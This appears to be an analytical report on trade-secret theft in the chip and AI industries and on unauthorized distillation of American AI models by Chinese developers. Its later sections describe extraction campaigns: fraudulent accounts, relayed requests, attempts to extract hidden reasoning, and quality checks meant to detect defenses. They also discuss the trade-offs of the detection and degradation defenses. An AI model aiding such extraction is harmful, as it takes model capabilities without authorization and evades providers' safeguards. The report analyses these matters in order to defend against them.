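The Chengdu venture had a more senior recruiter and a clearer link to a government. Choi spent 18 years at Samsung and then helped rescue SK Hynix's predecessor from near-bankruptcy by improving its DRAM process. In 2020 he obtained 460 billion won from the Chengdu government, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. Asia Business Daily reports that prosecutors put the sum at 400 billion. Choi, the Chengdu company and a former Samsung researcher named Oh are on trial under South Korea's law protecting industrial technology.

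Prosecutors say that Choi's company developed a 20-nanometre process in 18 months, which usually takes four to five years. The company produced trial wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) but never reached mass production. South Korean police valued the technology at $3.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung execs arrested for allegedly using stolen memory tech*. Choi denies a separate accusation that he tried to build a copy of an entire Samsung factory in China.

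By contrast, the former SK Hynix employee looks like an ordinary opportunist. According to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026), he leaked secrets about image sensors to several Chinese companies while looking for a new job.

Even less is public about a theft from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on the most advanced chips. ASML disclosed in its annual report for 2022 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It did not consider the loss material to its business, but told the authorities because the theft might have broken export rules. ASML did not identify a buyer, so its disclosure is not evidence that the theft was state-directed or that it was opportunistic.

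### A theft from TSMC for a Japanese supplier

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost secrets to a supplier in a friendly country. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, including details of the etching equipment for TSMC's newest generation of chips, the 2-nanometre. He wanted to help his new employer improve its machines and win more of TSMC's orders.

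The judge found that Chen's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance" (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organisational involvement. However, investigators found that the company's subsidiary still had TSMC's information in its cloud storage, according to *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*, a summary of the case in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

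In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and three TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. It gave a Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence a suspended 10-month sentence, and fined the subsidiary 150 million Taiwan dollars (about $5 million). On 30 July, Taiwan's Supreme Court made the sentences of Chen and the engineer given six years final by rejecting their appeals, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

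Chen's sentence is longer than any in the Micron or CXMT cases, although his case involved no Chinese company. He used much the same method as the engineers at UMC, who also relied on a colleague still working for the victim.

Another TSMC case may be closer to state-directed theft. In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents. According to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026), the charges grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to China's military. No court has tested that link yet. If it holds up, TSMC will have faced two thefts within about a year, one by an employee trying to impress his boss and one by an employee linked to China's military, and both will have started with collecting documents from inside the company.

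### Hired teams, suppliers and money

An AI company could lose its secrets in the same ways. A recruiter who hires one engineer gets what that person knows, but Stephen Chen could choose from a whole factory's staff because he had managed it. Choi recruited about 200 people from South Korea's chip industry, according to Asia Business Daily. A team like that needs few stolen files, because its members can correct one another's memories and already know how to work together. Hiring them is also mostly legal, so it is hard for a company to tell whether a rival is after its secrets or just making better offers.

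Ho left Micron six months before Wang and collected information from him while Wang still worked there. An AI company that checks its departing researchers should therefore also look at who they talk to after they leave, or at least warn remaining staff that a former colleague may make a friendly request for information. It should not rely on exit interviews, because Wang lied in his and one of the CXMT suspects pretended to be joining a fertilizer plant, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*.

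Thieves can also get secrets through a company's suppliers and partners. The TSMC case is one example. In another, the court that sentenced Kim in the retrial also sentenced a former employee of one of Samsung's partner companies, according to Asia Business Daily. An AI company's equivalents would be its cloud provider, its chipmakers, and the contractors who prepare its data or test its models. Some of them need detailed knowledge of how it trains and runs its models, and they may also serve its rivals. The company can limit what it shares with them, but it can't easily monitor what happens to the information afterwards. At UMC, the IT department found the stolen files, but a senior vice-president arranged for staff to keep using them.

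State backing mostly gave the firms money and time. Jinhua could spend billions on a plant before selling any chips, and CXMT could pay an engineer for six years. Neither needed a spy agency's hacking tools. The CXMT suspects took some precautions resembling a spy's. Investigators described front companies, frequent changes of office, indirect travel routes and a code of four heart symbols to warn colleagues of an arrest or a travel ban. These precautions were meant to hide a job from South Korea's intelligence service and get around Samsung's non-compete clauses, and would not have helped anyone break into a protected network.

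RAND's scale does not describe this kind of attacker well. Jinhua's funding was more than five times the budget of the strongest attackers on the scale, but it went into a factory, and the theft itself needed only employees with ordinary access. Planners who judge attackers by their resources should therefore ask how much an attacker can spend on the theft itself. The money available afterwards affects how many employees will be tempted to steal and how much damage a successful theft does.

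### Why copied weights are different

Chipmaking secrets take a long time to put to use. UMC allegedly had Micron's process documents, several of the people who had worked with them and a partner, Jinhua, with billions to spend. Nearly three years after the deal, Jinhua had still not reached full production. Choi's 18 months of work would have saved his company between two and a half and three and a half years, but it got only as far as trial wafers. A chipmaker with stolen documents still has to buy hundreds of specialised machines, tune each step and learn from failed batches, though the documents can shorten that work.

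Someone who steals model weights doesn't need that practice and can run the model immediately, given enough suitable hardware. Engineers might have to adapt the model to unfamiliar chips, but that is a much smaller job than bringing a factory into production.

This difference weakens the remedies available after a theft. The Entity List hurt Jinhua because the company still had to buy foreign machines after allegedly obtaining Micron's designs. A thief who already owns a data centre would not need to buy equipment to run a stolen model. Chip restrictions could limit how many copies the thief runs and make it harder to train a successor, but they could not take back the first copy. An AI company therefore has more reason than a chipmaker to spend its security budget on prevention.

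But stolen weights also go out of date faster than chipmaking secrets. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that courts were still hearing in 2026 how Samsung's recipes from 2016 had let CXMT skip years of research. Stolen weights would be nearly worthless to a buyer that took three years to exploit them, so patience is less useful in AI than in chipmaking.

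The chip cases are a closer guide to the theft of algorithmic insights. A rival that hires an AI team, like one that hires a chip team, gets much of the knowledge that the documents leave out. Park's 12 handwritten pages could as easily have held a training recipe, and a limit on large file transfers would not have stopped him.

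## Thefts and suspected spying at AI companies

AI companies have a shorter public record of theft than chipmakers do, and most of it dates from 2026. The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has gone furthest in court. A jury convicted him in January, but a judge has since thrown out half of the verdict.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's designs

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on technology for the data centres that train its AI models. He first uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment cited in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He continued uploading for about a year. He copied documents into Apple Notes and saved them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Security software that checks for company files leaving the network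 could miss a PDF made from pasted text.

A former Google engineer took more than 2,000 pages of documents, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

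Ding seems to have begun copying files before the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered him a job, although Axios had reported that he began shortly after the offer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer several months after he began moving files. He had begun looking for work in China in May 2022, so he may already have had his next job in mind, but there was no offer yet for Google to discover. Wang at Apple and Cao at Tesla also began copying well before any known offer.

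In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting the company, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices so that he would appear to be at work. Google found out about Zhisuan only in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload, when it learned that he had given a public presentation to investors in China. It then locked him out of its network. Around that time, he also downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer.

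Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury disagreed, but by that figure, access was far broader at Google than at Tesla (40 people) or Apple (2,700).

### Wanting to help China and taking orders from it

On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Jurors heard that in late 2023 he applied for a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Justice Department said the evidence also showed that he intended to benefit two bodies controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop a supercomputer and collaborating on custom AI chips.

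All of this concerns whom Ding hoped to help. The department's account of the trial mentions no official asking him for Google's designs or paying him to get them, so it contains no evidence that a government directed him to steal them.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not given the jury enough evidence that when Ding copied the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did not apply to the talent plan until months after that period. An engineer may copy files for his own business and realize only later that a government would help fund it.

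Ding's theft therefore fits the opportunistic account better than the January verdict suggested. He cited China's AI policies in his pitches to investors, so the state's encouragement probably helped him promote his company, but prosecutors did not prove that it led him to start copying.

Some descriptions of the case go well beyond the court record, which doesn't support counting Ding as a Chinese agent. After the verdict, an FBI assistant director said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". In October, a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint carried said that he had given the material to China. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never transferred it to anyone, and the Justice Department's summary of the trial doesn't mention a transfer.

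On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the seven remaining convictions. The sentence was above the guideline range of zero to six months but shorter than the 18 months Levandowski received for taking Google's files to Uber. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

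### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper, plugged it into a USB port and encrypted its contents. Prosecutors believe Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, put it there about two days earlier.

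National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* describes the complaint, which relies partly on camera footage. The footage allegedly shows Alfozan near the room several times, although he had no permission to enter it, and then checking behind the television on 5 October. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Investigators also say he asked a chatbot about building and hiding recorders, using an account associated with his wife. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

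Alfozan faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case should go to trial in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

The suspicion of state involvement comes from his connections to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said his phone showed frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom, Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. He, his wife and their son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reported that he had also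 opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searched an internal tool for OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, the state's AI company.

Much of this also has an ordinary explanation. His lawyers said that his wife's immigration status required her to leave the country by 12 October and that he was about to start parental leave. A man hoping for a job on a Saudi AI project would have his own reasons to find out what OpenAI was discussing with Saudi officials, though a Saudi intelligence officer would want the same information. To distinguish personal ambition from spying for the state, investigators would need evidence of an instruction or a payment, such as the payments in the Twitter case. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged either.

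The Saudi consulate's offer to pay his whole bond is harder to interpret. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse called it "a complete blank check" when he refused bail on 19 October. But the consulate made the offer after the arrest, and a government may want to help a well-connected citizen whether or not he was working for it.

On 24 November Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defense had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors objected that the defense was assuming their investigation was over. For now the case is evidence that someone wanted to listen to OpenAI's executives, but it does not support Coxon's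 claim about Chinese spies at the company.

The alleged method matters to a security team regardless of who was behind it. Limits on downloads don't prevent someone from recording a conversation, and executives may discuss a research idea before anyone writes it down. Sweeping rooms for planted devices is the right precaution against such recording, even when the suspect is an employee. OpenAI found the device within about two days, much faster than Google noticed Ding.

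### Disputes between American companies

The two largest disputes between American companies involve no foreign buyer, and OpenAI is the defendant in both. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that eight former xAI employees took source code for its Grok chatbot and other secrets when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts about "the conduct of OpenAI itself", according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

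Lin allowed xAI to try again, and it focused on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation. Her ruling does not settle whether Li took anything, but it shows that a company can do little about a rival that hires its engineers unless it has evidence that the rival asked for secrets or knowingly used them.

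Apple claims to have such evidence. Its suit, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns designs for consumer devices rather than AI models. Apple alleges that former employees already at OpenAI told job candidates which information to bring and how to avoid Apple's security controls, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). If that is true, each new thief had help from people who knew the controls, and a security team that planned only for an engineer acting alone would have underestimated the risk.

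On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides and other hiring records quickly. He also let Apple read private messages between two OpenAI employees named in the case, Chang Liu and Yu-Ting Peng, and question both under oath. He refused to give Apple fast access to OpenAI's hardware research. Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing Apple's secrets in March 2026, but OpenAI's expert disputes how the file was used.

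The next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination and not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Davila can enforce the agreement, but he has not ruled that OpenAI stole anything, and the company denies doing so.

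OpenAI made its own accusation that day. It alleged that a former employee, who had come from Apple and later returned there, had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts and then presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it has policies against using other companies' secrets. With hundreds of people moving from one company to the other, each has reason to worry about the people it hires as well as those it loses, because it can be sued over files a new recruit brings.

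### Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed

The most serious allegation of state involvement concerns Nvidia, which designs most of the chips at issue in America's export controls on AI. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

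Several facts no longer depend on unnamed officials. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November, resigned four days later, and returned after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. It also reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List on 23 November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

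The claim that Alice Huang was a spy still rests on anonymous sources. They had been briefed on classified surveillance, according to ABP Live's *Trump Knew Of Suspected Chinese Asset's Ties To Nvidia CEO, Report Says*, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence. The *Times* reported that officials believed Jensen Huang did not know of her alleged role, and that it was unclear what information she might have passed on, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties ‘Normal’ after spy allegations*. HeadTopics' *Alice Huang Linked to Nvidia AI Chips Through Megaspeed Amid Espionage Claims* repeats a further report that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, but adds that the date of any recruitment is unclear. If that report is true, the same service was behind this case and Yanjun Xu's.

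Officials speaking on the record have been more cautious. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy and that the FBI was investigating, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Singapore was investigating her ties to Chinese intelligence. Singapore's home affairs ministry denied that report but confirmed an investigation into Megaspeed, according to Mint's *Who is Alice Huang?*. China's embassy in Washington rejected the spying claims, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

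Jensen Huang told senators that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information, did not believe she was a spy, and never received a warning about her from the government. Nobody has publicly identified a trade secret that Nvidia lost. The better-supported concern is chip smuggling. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records that the *Times* cited. Smuggling would break export controls, but it isn't theft, since someone paid for the chips.

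Commercial motives could explain much of this. A company that needs billions of dollars of scarce chips has good reason to get close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A congressman quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. Such a job would have been valuable to an intelligence service or an ambitious executive.

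Nvidia had also flagged her company internally. Huang testified that Teter put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list in June 2025, but that he learned of it only later and could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia's lawyers had decided against selling to Megaspeed, and Huang, unaware of that decision, might still have been seeing one of its executives. Monitoring downloads and departing staff would not have caught this. An AI company that expects intelligence services to approach its people has to include its leaders in its security planning, and someone has to be willing to tell them whom to avoid.

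### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Ding took Google's designs for the machines that train models, and OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed its weights, source code or customer data. Companies can report only the thefts they find, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that intelligence services have not stolen weights. It is somewhat stronger evidence that employees have not, because companies catch them more often. Ding could use Google's designs to pitch investors on building a supercomputer, but weights would have been little use to him until he had built one to run them on.

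The table separates evidence that a state directed the suspected theft from evidence that the thief was opportunistic. Ding's case is the only one so far in which a court has found that a theft took place.

| Case | What fits state-directed theft | What fits opportunistic theft | What is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding and Google | Plans to work with two state-controlled bodies, but no known tasking | Copied files before a job offer, then founded his own company | Whether anyone in China received the files |
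| Alfozan and OpenAI | Searches about Saudi officials, contact with a royal, the consulate's bond offer | The royal was offering him a job, and no payment or instruction is public | Whether he planted the recorder, and for whom |
| xAI and OpenAI | Nothing public | Engineers moving to a direct rival | What Li or the others took, if anything |
| Apple and OpenAI | Nothing public | Alleged coaching of job candidates, with files going both ways | Whether either company used the other's secrets |
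| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Unnamed officials' conclusion that Alice Huang was a Chinese asset | Megaspeed's commercial need for chips | Whether she was an asset, and what she learned from Jensen Huang |

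## Copying models through their answers: company practice or state campaign?

American AI companies accuse several Chinese developers of distillation on a huge scale, meaning that they trained their own models on the American models' answers. The public evidence suggests that the developers are acting for themselves, under a government that promotes the technique and probably knows how they use it. But John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, called distillation part of the Chinese Communist Party's "playbook", the Taipei Times reported.

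### How answers become training data

A developer starts with questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and throws out the poor answers. It then adjusts its own model, the student, until the student tends to answer those questions the way the teacher did. If the examples are varied enough, the student also improves on questions it was not trained on.

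The number of examples can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models further, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic version, in which OpenAI's models wrote training material in languages other than Chinese and the researchers refined and scored it before training smaller models on it.

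A teacher model can also write practice tasks for the student model, or grade its attempts so the developer knows which to reinforce. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to reach the answer. OpenAI therefore hides its models' full reasoning from customers and shows them a summary.

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not prevent distillation, because distillers work from the answers the company sells to its customers. But a distiller gets less than someone who steals the weights. Distillation can transfer selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power.

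Distillation is not illegal in itself, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American complaint is about distillation without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' output to train competing ones. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection of model output could amount to intellectual-property theft. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further and describes the Chinese companies' efforts as illegal.

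### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | Evidence Anthropic gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions | Accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and request data that led to particular researchers |
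| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its published product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of these exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

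If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is good evidence that the companies were involved, since an unrelated customer's requests would be unlikely to match the profiles of several senior Moonshot employees. But Anthropic summarised the evidence without publishing the logs. It also competes with all three developers, and it used the announcement to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

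The evidence also leads only as far as company staff, and Anthropic did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered any of the three campaigns. DeepSeek's interest in political questions comes closest to a government's concerns, because Anthropic thinks the company was teaching its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. However, a company that sells a chatbot in China has its own reasons to want that.

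OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to Moolenaar's committee. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been used to try to get around its restrictions through outside services that hid the source of the requests, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

In September OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it was unsure whether all the operators were working together. It did not say how many attempts succeeded. Moonshot had denied in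 July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

In September, Anthropic also made a new allegation against Moonshot, saying it had relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days. The accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot are more credible because two rivals make them, though they would be more credible still if the rivals had worked separately. Both accusers share technical clues with other AI developers, so a mistaken identification by one could influence the other.

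### Awareness, encouragement and direction

The American government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory from the NSA (the country's electronic spying agency), CISA (its civilian cyber-defense agency) and the FBI. The advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three developers that Anthropic accused. The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

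The agencies wrote "Likely with Chinese government awareness" in their summary and "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government" in the section on attribution. Both phrases mean only that the government probably knew, not that an official asked for the data, paid for it or helped collect it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and inferred the government's awareness.

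The claim that Chinese officials knew about the copying meant little by September 2026, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations had been in the news since February and American officials had raised the subject in person in Chengdu. It would mean more if the agencies had shown that Chinese officials knew in 2024, before the public did, because they would then probably have learned it from the companies or from their own surveillance. The agencies may have classified evidence of this, but they did not mention any.

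The evidence that the government encourages distillation is firmer. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. One of them, a national policy for AI in manufacturing that eight government agencies published in January 2026, supports distillation as a way to make models for industry. Shanghai and Shenzhen also promote techniques that reduce the computing power a model needs. But Khaleej Times reported that none of the government documents instructed companies to distil American models. A manufacturer could follow the national policy by distilling a Chinese model.

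If unauthorised distillation is theft at all, the state encourages it only in the sense that it wants cheap, capable models and has not publicly objected to how companies get them. This is weaker encouragement than the company-specific grants that tempted the Coca-Cola chemist Xiaorong You.

State direction would require more, such as an instruction from a ministry or government payment for the accounts. The Reuters review can't rule that out, since a secret order wouldn't appear in a patent or a job advertisement. Still, the companies' behaviour looks commercial. The agencies describe them buying subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among developers and choosing routes to keep costs down, which an intelligence service would have less reason to do. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have also asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign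 models ends and organised collection begins. Companies carrying out a government order would be less likely to need that advice.

Yusuf Mahmood, who gave written testimony to Moolenaar's committee in April 2026, thinks the distinction may not last. He lists distillation among methods that tend to escalate and could eventually draw substantial support from China's security services. A company can prepare for this possibility without believing that it has already happened.

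The advisory also has a problem with its dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not say so. This possible error doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason not to treat every entry in the agencies' lists as established.

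China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. In the translation published by the National Law Review, the ministry's spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that AI companies use everywhere, including in the United States. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies' own reports show extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

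The ministry is right that the technique is normal, and the American agencies also call it legitimate. The charge of a double standard is less convincing, because the ministry says China shares its open models with foreign companies, while Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The ministry called such geographical restrictions unfair but did not address the alleged use of thousands of false accounts to get around them. Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in Chengdu, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

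### How much of China's progress it explains

The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work, and an American official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies base their judgment partly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests reflects how hard a company tried and is only weak evidence of how much its model improved. DeepSeek, the best-known of the six, had the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three developers in Anthropic's account, although it may have collected more from other models.

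The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The answers themselves may have cost little. At 5 cents per thousand tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's figure, and that price is more than ten times RAND's 2024 estimate of what a model costs to run. The agencies' objection makes more sense if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent developing the teacher models, but the agencies did not estimate that amount.

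A controlled experiment would train the same student model twice, once with distilled data and once without. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a related comparison, in which the company trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other received only what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning.

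The student model that saw the teacher's exact reasoning usually did better at first. After a further round of training, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a student picks up, but the results also suggest that a rival who sees only the ordinary answers may not lose much. The results don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, because both students learned from the teacher.

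Only the Chinese companies have the data to run that experiment on their own models. Outsiders could watch how Chinese models change as American companies block more accounts. If the models keep improving at the same pace, distillation is probably not the main reason for their progress. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to chips in November 2026, which could also slow the companies down.

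The size of the gap is uncertain. Michael Kratsios warned in a White House memo that distilled models could appear comparable on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If they only appear comparable, China has caught up less than its scores indicate. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers worried that developers who rely too heavily on distillation would end up waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation could therefore shorten an American company's lead with each release, but a rival would need its own research to overtake it.

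### What the defenses cost honest users

Companies usually start by checking who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often used those routes to set up false accounts. The extra checks burden students and small companies that have done nothing wrong, and determined distillers can get around them. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when it banned an account, a new one replaced it.

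A second defense is to look for patterns in the traffic. The American agencies suggest watching for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Group behavior probably matters most. Anthropic said that Moonshot's almost 300,000 relayed requests came through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day, which is too few for any single account to be noticed.

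Honest customers can look suspicious too. A company that has built Claude into its own software may send requests all night, and a researcher who tests models may send thousands of nearly identical questions. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and one in a thousand belongs to a distiller. If its detection system catches 95 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flags will be wrong.

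The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, or switch the account to a weaker model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider can do that only if it knows which accounts belong to them.

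Distillers may also be better than honest customers at spotting the change. The agencies say that the Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect this kind of defense. A law firm or hospital that uses a model for its daily work probably doesn't run such checks. Secretly weakened answers could therefore harm innocent customers more than they harm distillers, unless the provider gives them only to accounts it has already investigated. Adding random noise to everyone's answers would avoid singling anyone out but would make the model less accurate for all customers.

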